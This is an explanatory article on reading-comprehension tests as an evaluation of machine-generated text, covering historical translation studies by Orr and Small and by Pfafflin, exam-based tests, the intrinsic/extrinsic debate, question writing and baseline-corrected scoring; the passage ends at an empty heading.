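# Reading-Comprehension Tests as an Evaluation of Machine-Generated Text

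## What a comprehension test of generated text is

A reading-comprehension test evaluates machine-generated text by having a person read it and answer questions about the original document. The evaluator counts the correct answers. Researchers have used the method mostly on machine translations and automatic summaries, and sometimes on simplified versions of difficult documents. In each case, a program turns a source text into a candidate text, which should carry the same information or at least the important part of it. The reference text is a trusted human version of the same content, such as a professional translation.

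Translation is the clearest example, since the reader usually cannot read the source. An American physicist who knows no Russian, for instance, may have only a computer translation of a Soviet journal article. Orr and Small (1967) built a test around that situation, funded by the US Air Force, in *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*. They took 37 Russian articles in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering and obtained three English versions of each: the raw output of the Air Force's IBM translation system, the same output corrected by an editor, and a human translation. Graduate students in the three fields read the articles and answered four-option multiple-choice questions.

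One physics passage is about thin layers of frozen hydrogen. The raw machine version contains sentences such as "She/it effectively colder for deuterium than for protium." One question is about when certain crystals line up perpendicular to the surface beneath them, and the correct choice is zinc above 0.7 of its melting temperature. A patient reader can find that fact in the machine's English, although the text uses "sublayer" where the question uses "substrate."

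In physics, students who read the human translations answered 83.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.0% for the edited machine output and 75.6% for the raw machine output. The gap between human translation and raw output was 8 points in physics and 12.5 in earth sciences, with electrical engineering in between. The raw output affected time more than accuracy, and the physics students needed 27% longer with it than with the human translation.

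The procedure has four steps.

1. Someone writes questions from the source text or from a reference text. Orr and Small's question writer worked from the human translations, after a specialist who read Russian had corrected them.
2. The reader gets the questions and the candidate text, and no other version of the same material. Whatever the reader learns about the source has to come through the candidate.
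3. The evaluator marks the answers against a key. Multiple choice makes this mechanical, while free answers call for judgment about what counts as correct.
4. The evaluator compares the score with a control, usually the score of readers who had the reference text or the source itself.

A comprehension score for machine output means very little without a score for human translations, but this comparison is easy to neglect. Orr and Small's electrical engineers got 52% right with the raw machine output, but only 63% right even with the human translations, because their test contained more questions that required inference.

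A control group can also show how many questions people can answer without reading the text. Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, gave 41 questions on Russian engineering texts to 27 engineers who had read no translation. They averaged 14.6 correct answers, compared with about 10 expected from random guessing. Other engineers averaged 28.4 with machine translations and 32.7 with human ones. Machine translations therefore raised the average by about 14 correct answers and human translations by about 18, so machine translations provided roughly three quarters of the gain that human ones did.

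Evaluators more often use measures that involve no test. Judges may rate a translation on a scale for adequacy (how much of the information it conveys) and fluency (how well it reads). Word-overlap scores such as BLEU (for translations) and ROUGE (for summaries) count the words and short word sequences that a candidate shares with a reference text. Evaluators use that similarity as a stand-in for quality. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) calls such a stand-in a "proxy".

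Readers' opinions of a text can differ from how well they understand it, as they did in Pfafflin's experiment. Only 10% of the engineers who gave an opinion of the machine translations called them adequate in themselves, against 87% for the human translations. Most thought the machine translations good enough only for deciding whether to order a better one. Yet readers of the machine translations gave about four fewer correct answers out of 41, and when a second group could look back at the passages while answering, the difference fell to about two and was no longer statistically significant. Pfafflin attributed the harsh opinions partly to irritation at the grammar and partly to effort. Readers spent 4.6 minutes on a machine-translated passage and 3.7 on a human one, so the opinions partly reflected extra effort that the count of correct answers didn't measure.

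### Intrinsic or extrinsic?

Researchers usually divide evaluations into intrinsic and extrinsic. As Belz (2009) defines them in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, an intrinsic evaluation assesses the properties of a system in its own right, for instance by comparing its output with reference texts, and an extrinsic evaluation assesses the system's effect on something outside it, such as people's performance at a task. Ratings and overlap scores are intrinsic. Belz complained that the field had come to use intrinsic evaluations almost exclusively. Researchers validated automatic scores against human ratings but never validated the ratings, so no result could show the ratings to be wrong. In one experiment that Belz cites, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but did better on a diagnostic test with the descriptions.

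The literature disagrees on whether a comprehension test is an extrinsic evaluation, even though it measures how people perform. In May 1998 the US government completed SUMMAC, the first large evaluation of automatic summarizers run independently of their developers. In two of its tasks, analysts used summaries to judge whether documents were relevant or which category they belonged to. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference (SUMMAC)* (2000) calls both tasks extrinsic, but it calls the third, question answering, intrinsic because it measures "informativeness." *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) also calls question answering intrinsic, but one page earlier it lists "question-answering and comprehension tasks" among extrinsic evaluations, with a 1992 study of readers by Morris, Kasper and Adams as the example. Later authors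 mostly call such tests extrinsic. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2024) makes question answering one of three extrinsic tasks for summaries, and *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to comprehension questions about translations.

Much of this apparent conflict comes from using the name "question answering" for two different procedures. In SUMMAC, three evaluators wrote questions for a topic, marked the passages in each source text that answered them, and then checked whether a summary contained those passages with enough context to make sense. Nobody answered the questions, which served as a checklist for inspecting the text. A program that measured overlap between summaries and the answer key gave nearly the same scores (a correlation above 0.97). In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, 20 university students read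 an article or a summary and typed in answers while a web page timed them. Mani and colleagues' two labels are consistent with their own definitions. The SUMMAC test is intrinsic because it judges the summary directly, and a test with readers is extrinsic because it judges the summary by its effect on another task.

There is still disagreement about whether readers who answer an examiner's questions are using the text or only helping to find out what it contains. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report of a talk by the information-retrieval researcher Karen Sparck Jones, quotes definitions from Sparck Jones and Galliers (1996) that help with this question. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective, and extrinsic criteria to its function in a larger setting. In their example, the quality of a translation program's output is an intrinsic criterion for the program, and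 the ease of editing that output is an extrinsic one. For the whole operation, including the editors, the speed of producing a finished translation is intrinsic, and the translation's value for some purpose "such as literature scanning" is extrinsic.

So the label depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. A reader's understanding lies outside a translation program that exists to put words on a page, but if the program exists to convey information, understanding is its objective and the test uses readers to measure it.

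Authors who call the test extrinsic often also treat it as a measure of the text itself. Pu and colleagues defend their question-answering task as a real use, arguing that people read summaries instead of articles to get key facts quickly. They then interpret the scores as the amount of useful information in the summary, which is close to SUMMAC's "informativeness." *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise presents comprehension questions as a measure of "fitness for purpose" because they check whether key information survives translation. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a paper on a test set for Quebec French grammar, reproduces a standard form for describing human evaluations. The form puts comprehension questions under measurements of how people interact with a text, next to reading speed and eye tracking. It puts finding information, scored by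 speed and success, under task performance. These categories are hard to separate in practice, since a reader who searches an article for the answer to a question is finding information.

This choice affects what a score can show. Suppose readers of a translated article answer 75% of the questions correctly. If the test is a probe of content, the score shows that the translation preserved much of what the question writer thought to ask about. If the test is a measure of use, the score predicts how well real readers will manage, but only to the extent that the examiner's questions match theirs. An analyst who scans Soviet journals to decide which articles deserve a proper translation, for example, has little need to know how zinc crystals line up. Pfafflin's engineers thought the machine translations were good enough for that kind of screening, but neither experiment tested this.

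This distinction also determines how to treat reading time. An evaluator using the test as a probe should give readers as much time as they want, while one measuring use should count time as part of the result. When Pu and colleagues wrote questions from full news articles, students with the article got 51% of the answers exactly right in 212 seconds, and students with a summary got 24% in 83 seconds. Whether the summaries succeeded depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

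The source of the questions also matters, and the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" can suggest the opposite of what was done. SUMMAC's "intrinsic" questions covered what an analyst writing a report on a topic would need to know. The questions in Pu and colleagues' "extrinsic" test came from the articles, or from human summaries of them, and were not written for a particular user.

In the same study, Pu and colleagues compared 14 automatic intrinsic scores with the students' results on all three tasks. The scores tracked results on question answering well, but most did not track results on classifying articles or judging how similar two articles were. This would be odd if question answering were the same kind of use as the other two tasks, but it makes sense if question answering mainly measures how much content the summary holds. This evidence on the dispute is suggestive at best, because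 Pu and colleagues wrote one of their two question sets from the same human summaries that reference-based scores rely on, which may explain some of the agreement.

A comprehension test with human readers is best seen as extrinsic in method, because people have to do something with the text, but as mostly a measure of content. It is evidence of usefulness only to the extent that its questions resemble those that readers bring to the text, and even then it does not observe real use. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) reserves the term "impact evaluation" for studies of whether a deployed system changes an outcome somebody cares about, and finds very few of them. Its example is a study in which language models handled written health scenarios well but did much worse when people described the same problems in their own, often confused, words.

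### A short chronology

- 1960s: Pfafflin at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and then Orr and Small, gave engineers and graduate students comprehension tests on machine translations from Russian. A National Academies report on machine translation discussed an early version of Orr and Small's study.
- 1990s, translation: the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set a comprehension test beside adequacy and fluency ratings in its comparisons of translation systems.
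- 1990s and 2000s, summaries: Morris, Kasper and Adams tested readers of condensed texts in 1992, SUMMAC followed in 1998, and by 2009 Belz could find hardly any extrinsic evaluation in language technology.
- From the mid-2010s: programs began to write and answer the questions. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, list attempts for translation from 2015 onward, and Ito and colleagues trace a run of summary metrics from 2019 to 2021.
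- Now: large language models do both jobs, for translated paragraphs in the work of Fernandes and colleagues, for medical translations in *AskQE*, and for summaries of long documents in *LongSumEval* (2026).

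## Writing the questions

A comprehension score depends on the questions as much as on the text. Two evaluators could get quite different percentages for the same translation if one asked about names and dates and the other about the argument. Nobody can remove this dependence completely, but a few rules help keep a question set from favouring one candidate text over another.

Questions should come from the source text, or from a human translation checked against it, and never from the candidate. A writer who works from the candidate can ask only about what the machine conveyed. If the system dropped a name, no question will cover it, and if it reversed a meaning, the wrong version will end up in the answer key. In *ILR-Based MT Comprehension Test with Multi-Level Questions* (Jones, Herzog and colleagues, 2007), the two question writers, a testing specialist and an Arabic instructor, worked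 only from the Arabic documents and the human translations, and saw no machine output while they wrote the questions or marked the answers.

Questions written from a human translation pick up the translator's vocabulary, such as "substrate" in Orr and Small's question about zinc. A reader who understood the machine translation of a passage could therefore get a question wrong because of one word. The score then mixes loss of content with differences in wording, though this is arguably fair, since a physicist needs the standard terms anyway.

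The questions should also cover the whole text evenly, and their wording should not give the answers away. *Machine Translation for Government Applications* (Jones, Shen and Herzog, 2009) gives an example from an Arabic report on the attack on the USS Cole, an American warship. The question is "What is said about a warning before this incident?" and the answer is that there was none. The machine translation garbled the negative, and everyone who read it answered incorrectly, while everyone who read the human translation answered correctly. A question about why there had been no warning would have revealed the answer.

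Finally, the writer should try the questions out on readers and throw away the ones that don't work. Orr and Small did this more thoroughly than most later evaluators, and their procedure is the best example.

### Literal, paraphrase and inference questions

Orr and Small sorted their questions into three types:

- A literal question has its answer directly and fully in the text.
- A paraphrase question also has its full answer in the text, but in different words.
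- An inference question has no ready answer in the text. The reader has to understand more than a single word or sentence and then generalize, combine or draw a conclusion.

One short passage can support all three kinds of question. *Evaluation of MT Systems by TOEFL* (Tomita, Shirai and colleagues, 1993) reprints an English exam text about a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The text names diarrhea as the most common symptom, so a question about the most common symptom is literal. It also says that a person falls ill after four or five days, so a question about the "incubation period" is a paraphrase. Another question is about the safest month for eating seafood, with July, August, September and November as the options. The reader has to infer November because the text says the bacterium turns up most often between June and September.

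Forcada, Scarton and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires*, have no paraphrase category but add "reorganization", for questions that require the reader to combine facts stated in different parts of the text. For example, another passage from Tomita and colleagues gives 1849 as the year Elizabeth Blackwell graduated from medical school and 1857 as the year she opened a hospital, and the question is how many years passed between the two. Forcada and colleagues reserve "inference" for questions that also need knowledge of the world.

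The researchers took their questions from a collection for learners of German, where 79% were literal, 12% reorganization and 9% inference. To score a translation, they averaged the marks within each type and added the three averages, with a weight for each. Even with equal weights, one inference question affects the total almost nine times as much as one literal question, because inference questions are rarer. The researchers tried equal weights, weights of 1, 2 and 3 so that harder questions counted for more, and a score from literal questions alone. The choice made little difference, since under all three the only statistically significant gap among four translation systems was between Google Translate and a baseline they had built.

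### Orr and Small's tests

Orr and Small picked complete journal articles, totaling about 20,000 words for each of their three fields. Consultants helped them choose articles that were typical of Russian journals and consisted mainly of text, not figures. They looked for articles already translated for an American professional society, so that they would have a good human version before the questions were written. A specialist in reading tests wrote the questions, and experts in each field reviewed them.

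Orr and Small judged that adequate coverage required about one question per hundred words, or roughly 200 per field. They wrote more than twice as many: 495 in physics, 549 in earth sciences and 445 in electrical engineering. Groups of 50, 45 and 35 graduate students, respectively, took these trial versions with essentially no time limit and finished in four to eight hours. Orr and Small calculated three statistics from the students' answers.

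- **Item difficulty** is the share of readers who answer a question correctly, so a high figure means an easy question.
- **Item-test correlation** measures how closely success on one question goes with a high score overall. A negative value means that strong readers miss the question more often than weak ones, which usually points to an ambiguous question or a wrong key.
- **Reliability** measures how consistently the whole test ranks readers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Orr and Small used a standard formula, Kuder-Richardson 20: r = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²). Here k is the number of questions, p is the share of readers who get a given question right, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If success on one question had nothing to do with success on another, s² would equal the sum of the p(1 − p) terms and r would be 0.

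They dropped questions that almost everyone answered and questions with a negative correlation, while making sure the rest still covered the articles. That left 221 questions in physics, 189 in earth sciences and 225 in electrical engineering.

The final tests had reliabilities of .92, .92 and .91. Orr and Small calculated reliability on thirds of each test and scaled it up with another standard formula, which gives 3r/(1 + 2r) for the full test if each third has reliability r. The thirds must therefore have had reliabilities of a little under .8. The full-test figures are good for an exam, but they measure how consistently the test ranks readers. A test could rank readers just as consistently if the translations made no difference to anybody's score, so the evidence that it separates translations has to come from comparing scores across translations.

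Question selection also affects what the percentages mean. Questions that everyone can answer are useless for comparing translations, but some of them presumably cover facts that come through in any version. Leaving them out probably makes the final score understate how much of an article readers understood.

Orr and Small made the tests fairly easy to keep readers motivated. In physics, 88% of readers of the human translation got the median question right, compared with 75% of readers of the raw machine output. In electrical engineering, the figures were 65% and 50%. About 40% of the electrical engineering questions were inference questions, compared with a little over a quarter in physics.

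Another question on the hydrogen passage illustrates what readers of the raw output had to do. The passage compares protium and deuterium, two isotopes of hydrogen, frozen onto the same surface. Because the isotopes have different melting points, the surface is in effect colder for deuterium, which the article suggests is why the two frozen layers differ in "texture." The question is what this variation in effective temperature may have led the two isotopes to show, and the options are different atomic weights, preferential orientations, reactions to impurities, and numbers of sides in their lattices.

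The relevant sentence in the machine's version starts "It is possible that namely this temperature dependency of texture one should explain" and ends in a string of nouns about isotopes. The reader also has to know that "texture" means the way the crystals line up, which is clear only from the previous paragraph, on zinc and cadmium. Someone who combines the two paragraphs will choose "preferential orientation". By Orr and Small's definitions this looks like an inference question, because no single sentence contains the answer.

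#### The final test

Reading tests usually use short excerpts. With complete articles, readers might have spent much of their time searching for the right paragraph, so Orr and Small placed each page of questions next to the page of text it covered and keyed the questions to numbered paragraphs. This kept readers going for hours, but the reading times leave out the searching that a real user would have to do.

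The final readers were 384 advanced graduate students at about thirty universities, 120 in physics, 144 in earth sciences and 120 in electrical engineering. Orr and Small divided each test into three parts and made three versions of the test book. The physics books looked like this:

| | Articles 1–4 | Articles 5–8 | Articles 9–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book 1 | Human | Edited machine | Raw machine |
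| Book 2 | Raw machine | Human | Edited machine |
| Book 3 | Edited machine | Raw machine | Human |

Statisticians call this arrangement a Latin square. Each kind of translation appears once in every row and column, so each comes early, in the middle and late in the session. Neither practice nor fatigue can therefore favour one kind. Every student read all three kinds, on different articles, so an unusually strong student raised the average for all three. Orr and Small assigned the books at random.

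Students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary. A bell rang every ten minutes, and they circled the number of the question they were on. This gave Orr and Small three scores: the percentage correct, the time taken, and the number of correct answers per ten minutes. The times below are for one third of a test.

| Field | Score | Human | Edited machine | Raw machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
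| Physics | Correct | 83.6% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| | Minutes | 87 | 98 | 110 |
| | Correct per 10 min. | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Earth sciences | Correct | 79.5% | 75.8% | 67.1% |
| | Minutes | 72 | 82 | 92 |
| | Correct per 10 min. | 7.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Electrical engineering | Correct | 63.0% | 60.6% | 52.2% |
| | Minutes | 108 | 112 | 124 |
| | Correct per 10 min. | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Raw machine output was significantly worse than both the edited output and the human translation on every score in every field. The edited output was significantly worse than the human translation in physics and earth sciences, but not in electrical engineering.

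The number of correct answers per ten minutes reflects both accuracy and speed, and it fell by 27 to 32% for raw machine output. This drop is easy to misread as a loss of accuracy alone. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a National Academies publication that drew on a preliminary report of the study, put the "comprehension level" of physicists 29% lower with raw output than with human translation. That figure matches the drop in correct answers per ten minutes, but the share of questions that physicists got right fell by only about 10%, or 8 points.

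In this experiment, harder questions lowered scores without separating the translations any better. In all three fields, readers did best on literal questions, worse on paraphrases and worst on inferences, whichever translation they had. The gap between human translation and raw machine output was almost as large on inference questions as on the others, and human translation and edited output did not differ significantly on inference questions.

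The study's main weakness is that the typed input contained errors. A translator who compared the machine output with the Russian found misspelled words that the computer's dictionary could not match: 66 in physics, 98 in earth sciences and 432 in electrical engineering. Orr and Small thought these errors had probably made the machine translations harder to understand, but could not estimate by how much. The scores therefore reflect the Air Force's whole operation, including its typing, and may be unfair to the translation program. The study also had no group of readers who answered without any text, so it is unclear how much graduate students in these fields already knew.

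### Borrowing an exam

Orr and Small wrote 1,489 questions and kept 635. Using a language exam avoids this work, because a testing organization has already written the passages and questions and tried them on learners. The evaluator runs the passages through a translation system and gives the translations to native speakers of the target language, who take the exam as a reading test in their own language.

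Tomita and colleagues took their questions from the TOEFL, the English exam that many American and Canadian universities require of foreign applicants. Tomita had presented the idea at a workshop in *Application of the TOEFL Test to the Evaluation of English-Japanese MT* (1992). The researchers took reading passages from four practice tests in a guidebook, ran them through three commercial English-to-Japanese systems, and translated the questions and answer options by hand. Sixty Japanese students took the tests. Each test mixed passages from the different systems, and 20 students read each system's version of a given passage.

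The results were converted to the TOEFL scale, where the maximum is 677 and some universities require 550. The best system scored 477, and the other two scored in the same range. A large part of the appeal of such a score is that people who have never heard of adequacy ratings can understand it.

The translated questions caused problems, though. Sometimes the human translator and the system chose different Japanese words for the same key term, and students who had understood the outline of a passage couldn't find the answer. In other cases, both left the name of a food-poisoning bacterium in its original form, and students could answer by matching the two. The system that left the most English words untranslated scored relatively well. Tomita and colleagues noted that Japanese readers with some English may be better off with an untranslated word than with a wrong translation, so the system's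 score partly reflects the readers' English.

Some students also put little effort into reading such unpleasant text. Scores rose markedly in a second round that offered prizes, but that round also added a fourth system.

Fuji, Hatanaka and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation Method for Determining Groups of Users Who Find MT "Useful"*, made readers' English ability the subject of their experiment. They recruited 183 people who had taken the TOEIC, an exam in English for international communication, and sorted them into twelve groups by score. Everyone answered five sets of 40 questions: one in the original English, two in Japanese from two translation systems, and two with the English and the machine's Japanese side by side.

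With the English alone, average scores ranged from about 20 out of 40 in the weakest groups to over 30 in the strongest. With the machine translation alone, nearly every group averaged about 20. Readers with TOEIC scores above about 695 did significantly worse with the translation than with the original, and no group did significantly better. With both texts, readers below 695 did significantly better than with the English alone, and the weakest groups averaged about 25. Roughly 90% of people who took the TOEIC in Japan in one month of 2000 scored below 695, so Fuji and colleagues concluded that most of them would benefit from having a machine translation next to the original.

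This finding is more practical than a ranking of the two systems, which the test could hardly tell apart. But the design was weaker than a Latin square. Each of the five conditions had its own exam paper, so any difference in difficulty between papers would look like an effect of the translation. Fuji and colleagues also translated the questions by machine, which probably avoided some of the mismatched key terms that Tomita and colleagues had run into, but garbled some questions.

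An exam can also help developers decide what to fix. In *Evaluation Experiment for Reading Comprehension of Machine Translation Outputs*, Fuji (1999) took newspaper and magazine texts from the Eigo Kentei, an English exam used in Japan, and prepared seven versions of each. The first was raw machine output, the second had its words and noun compounds corrected, the third also had its other compounds corrected, and so on up to a human translation. About 500 university students each read one version. On an article about coffee and heart attacks, with five questions, students who read either of the first two versions scored below about 60%, while those who read any of the other five scored above about 75%.

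The only significant improvement came when the other compounds were corrected. Students' ratings of how understandable and fluent the texts were, however, rose gradually all the way to the human translation. Fuji concluded that readers can get a lot of information from text they consider incomprehensible, and that the comprehension test is therefore better suited to judging current systems. Another possible explanation is that five questions on a 340-word article are too few to register the later corrections. In *Translation Errors and Incomprehensibility*, Matsuzaki, Fujita and colleagues later studied the same problem on a larger scale, with 795 people answering language-exam questions in three machine translations and two human ones. The researchers classified the errors in each translation to find which types harmed readers' answers most.

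A weakness of all these experiments is that exam texts are not the texts people need translated. TOEFL passages are short and contain little beyond what the questions require. Tomita and colleagues saw this as an advantage, and for an exam it is, but someone using machine translation to skim foreign web pages has to find the important parts of a much longer and messier text. Some exam questions also test the language itself. One question on the food-poisoning passage is about the meaning of "cramp", which is reasonable for a learner of English but has little to do with whether a Japanese translation works.

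#### The US defence tests

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Defense Language Institute, which trains American military linguists, had the same difficulty and partly solved it. They wanted to know how an English speaker with a machine translation would do on the Arabic version of the Defense Language Proficiency Test, which military linguists take. They wrote a new test by the same rules instead of using the real questions because, as Jones and colleagues explain, the exam is expensive to make, people's careers depend on it, and wider use would expose its contents.

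The evaluation uses the exam's scale, which US agencies share, for both texts and questions. Level 1 texts are simple announcements and notes, Level 2 texts are factual reports and instructions, and Level 3 texts are editorials and essays with arguments and hypotheses. For an Arabic talk show, a Level 1 question asks where the broadcast comes from, a Level 2 question asks for at least two objectives of the programme, and a Level 3 question asks what the guest emphasizes across two paragraphs. Readers answer in their own words.

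Jones, Shen and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Translation Quality by Testing English Speakers*, gave the first version of the test, with 68 documents and 173 questions, to 69 English speakers. With machine translations, they answered 75% of the questions correctly at Level 1, 76% at Level 2 and 51% at Level 3, compared with 95%, 91% and 79% with human translations. Passing a level requires 70% at that level and at every level below it, a rule that Jones, Gibson and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Human Readability of Machine Generated Text*, took from the military exam. English speakers with machine translations could therefore pass Level 2 in Arabic, but not Level 3. When a speech recognizer first transcribed the Level 2 texts from recordings, getting about 27% of the words wrong, readers of the resulting translations no longer passed Level 2.

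An official who knows the scale can interpret "Level 2" immediately, but may read too much into it. A linguist who passes Level 2 has shown an ability that should carry over to other Arabic texts, while a reader who passes using a machine translation has shown only that one system handled certain documents well enough. The researchers hoped that the scores would predict performance on real tasks, but in 2005 they still listed that as a question for future work.

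Jones, Herzog and colleagues were also puzzled that machine translation did worse than they expected at Level 1, the simplest material. The systems might have been bad at simple texts, or their developers might not have prepared them for announcements and notes. For the next test the researchers therefore replaced the exam-style documents with newswire, newsgroup posts, broadcast news and talk radio that the US Defense Department's research agency had collected to evaluate these systems. They wrote 228 questions on 24 documents totalling about 12,200 words, nearly twice Orr and Small's rate. Forty-nine people took the test, and each read every document in only one version, either the human or the machine translation.

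Readers answered 95% of the questions correctly with human translations and 74% with machine translations. The results by level were:

| Level of question | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and below | 97% | 77% |
| 2 | 96% | 82% |
| 2+ | 91% | 76% |
| 3 | 88% | 51% |

At Level 3 the gap between human and machine translation is 37 points, compared with 14 to 20 points at the other levels. Harder documents may account for much of this gap. Most Level 3 documents in the Arabic test came from talk radio, where the machine first had to recognize the speech, so level and genre were not independent, as Jones and colleagues point out. This may also explain why the result differs from that of Orr and Small, who asked every type of question about the same articles and found that inference questions separated the translations no better than literal ones.

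The new material also contained no true Level 1 documents, so the question writers asked for simple facts, such as personal and place names, from harder documents. Readers answered 71% of the questions about personal names correctly, and 83% of the others. The machine translation of one broadcast was fairly accurate overall but had lost the one name needed for the answer, and no reader could answer the question. By contrast, everyone who read a very garbled set of instructions for a foot massage could still tell that one should start with oil.

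In 2007 the laboratory moved closer to what users do by adapting part of a qualification test for army intelligence soldiers. The soldiers read a translated interview with a local civilian and filled in a form with details such as name and address. They were about 30% accurate when the system translated automatically recognized speech. They did better when it translated an error-free transcript, in some cases well enough for the translation to be useful. Jones and colleagues note that the system had not been designed for this kind of conversation.

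## Readers, controls and scores

Suppose engineers correctly answer 69% of the questions on a set of machine-translated passages. Some of those answers come from what the engineers already knew, and some are lucky guesses. The score would also change if the passages were easier, or if the readers were stronger, more used to machine English, or allowed to look back at the passage while answering. To measure what the translation contributed, an evaluator has to control for all of these factors.

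The 69% is the score of the machine translations in Pfafflin's experiment at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The experiment was small, but it dealt with nearly all of these problems.

### Pfafflin's experiment

Pfafflin took eight passages of 275 to 593 words from *Elektrosviaz*, a Russian journal of electrical engineering, and compared IBM's machine translations with the human translations in the journal's English edition. For each passage she picked a volume and page at random and searched from there, skipping any with graphs or equations. Most of the passages therefore came from the introductions to articles. Two electrical engineers, working from the Russian, wrote four to seven four-option questions on each passage, 41 in all. Readers of either translation got the same questions.

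The readers were a random selection of the laboratory's technical staff with a background in electrical engineering. Before the main test, 27 readers answered the questions without any translation and averaged 14.6, compared with 10.25 for random guessing.

In the main test, 64 engineers each read four passages in human translation and four in machine translation. Nobody could read the same passage in both versions, because the first reading would have helped with the second. Each engineer's two scores therefore came from different passages, and Pfafflin had to make sure that neither kind of translation got the easier ones. She ordered the passages with an 8-by-8 Latin square, the arrangement Orr and Small used for their test books. She then combined the square with four patterns of human (H) and machine (M) translations: HHHHMMMM, MMMMHHHH, HMHMHMHM and MHMHMHMH. She assigned two engineers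 to each combination of passage order and pattern.

The engineers had unlimited time to read each passage but could not return to it after starting its questions. Scaled to the full 41 questions, scores were 32.7 for human translations and 28.4 for machine translations, a difference significant at the 1% level.

### Correcting for the no-text baseline

The score of the 27 engineers who read nothing is the floor from which to measure. Suppose a reader learns the answer to a question from the text with probability t. When she doesn't, she falls back on prior knowledge or a guess, as the 27 engineers did, and succeeds with probability b. Her overall chance of a correct answer, p, is then t + (1 − t)b, and solving for t gives

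t = (p − b)/(1 − b).

With Pfafflin's numbers, this becomes (score − 14.6)/(41 − 14.6). The result is 18.1/26.4, or 69%, for the human translations and 13.8/26.4, or 52%, for the machine translations. The table also includes her second test, in which readers could look back at the passages.

| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| First test, from memory: correct out of 41 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| Raw percentage | 80% | 69% |
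| Corrected percentage | 69% | 52% |
| Second test, looking back allowed: correct out of 41 | 34.1 | 32.2 |
| Raw percentage | 83% | 79% |
| Corrected percentage | 74% | 67% |

In the first test, the raw scores are 10.5 points apart and the corrected scores are 16 points apart. The correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, so it can change the size of a gap but not its direction, and it can't make an insignificant difference significant. It is most useful for expressing one score as a proportion of another. Readers of the machine translations did 87% as well as readers of the human ones on raw scores, and 76% as well on corrected scores.

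Subtracting only the chance score of 10.25 would have given 73% and 59%. These scores are too high for both translations because they include credit for what the engineers already knew about their field. The baseline of 14.6 is an average over only 27 people, but if the true figure were 13 or 16, the corrected scores would move by two or three points, which doesn't affect any conclusion here.

The formula also assumes that a reader who learns nothing from a text does as well on the questions as someone who never saw it. This assumption fails when a translation misleads, because a reader who believes a garbled sentence may get a question wrong that she might otherwise have guessed right. The corrected score then falls below the share of answers that readers learned from the text, though an evaluator may accept this as a penalty for misleading them.

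Baselines well above chance are normal even for professionally written tests. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, without the passages. The students scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension." Freedle and Kostin disputed this conclusion, and Katz and colleagues defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. There was little doubt that people can answer some of the questions without the passages, which Powers and Wilson (1993) accept in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, a report from the company that makes the exam.

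The dispute matters less for evaluating generated text than for college admissions. An exam has to measure how well a person reads, so points earned without reading the passage are a defect. An evaluator is comparing texts and can subtract those points as a baseline. But scores without the passage correlate with verbal ability, so a baseline is valid only for the group of readers it came from. Pfafflin's came from the same pool of engineers as her main test, and a baseline from a group such as first-year students would not have worked.

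A high baseline also wastes questions, because a question that people can answer without the text does little to distinguish two versions of it. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) describes a way of writing questions that keeps the baseline low. Each question has four options. One is correct, one is a plausible misreading of the relevant sentences, one borrows from another part of the passage, and one has no support in the passage but sounds reasonable to somebody who hasn't read it. In a pilot, readers guessed the answer first, then read the paragraph, then answered again without it. The researchers marked a question for revision if more than 60% of readers got it right before reading, or if fewer than 50% or more than 95% did afterwards.

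The finished question set, OneStopQA, had a baseline of about 32% among crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. The baseline for RACE, a widely used set of questions from school examinations, was about 39%. Crowd workers who had the passages scored 81% on OneStopQA and 75% on RACE. The formula above converts these scores to 72% and 58%, which widens the gap from 6 points to 14. RACE also had many faulty questions. All three judges of a question agreed that it had no single correct answer in 18% of cases, compared with 3% for OneStopQA.

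According to *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*, a preprint, experts have long called for checking whether questions can be answered without the passage, but test makers have not universally adopted the practice. Some evaluators screen readers instead. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, excluded anyone who reported an education in the subject of the texts, because people in their pilot studies seemed to rely on their own knowledge. Screening lowers the score readers would get without the text, but it doesn't measure that score. The same problem arises with model readers, whose training data may have included the source text.

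Some people are more willing to guess than others, so if readers can leave questions blank, the scores partly measure boldness. The simplest remedy is to require an answer to every question, as Orr and Small did. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) added a fifth option to the OneStopQA questions, for cases where the passage doesn't support the question or any of the answers. A reader whose text has lost the relevant sentence can then report this instead of guessing. But readers also use the option when they find a question hard. They chose it for 12 to 14% of the questions even with human-written texts that contained the answers.

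### Readers, passages and practice

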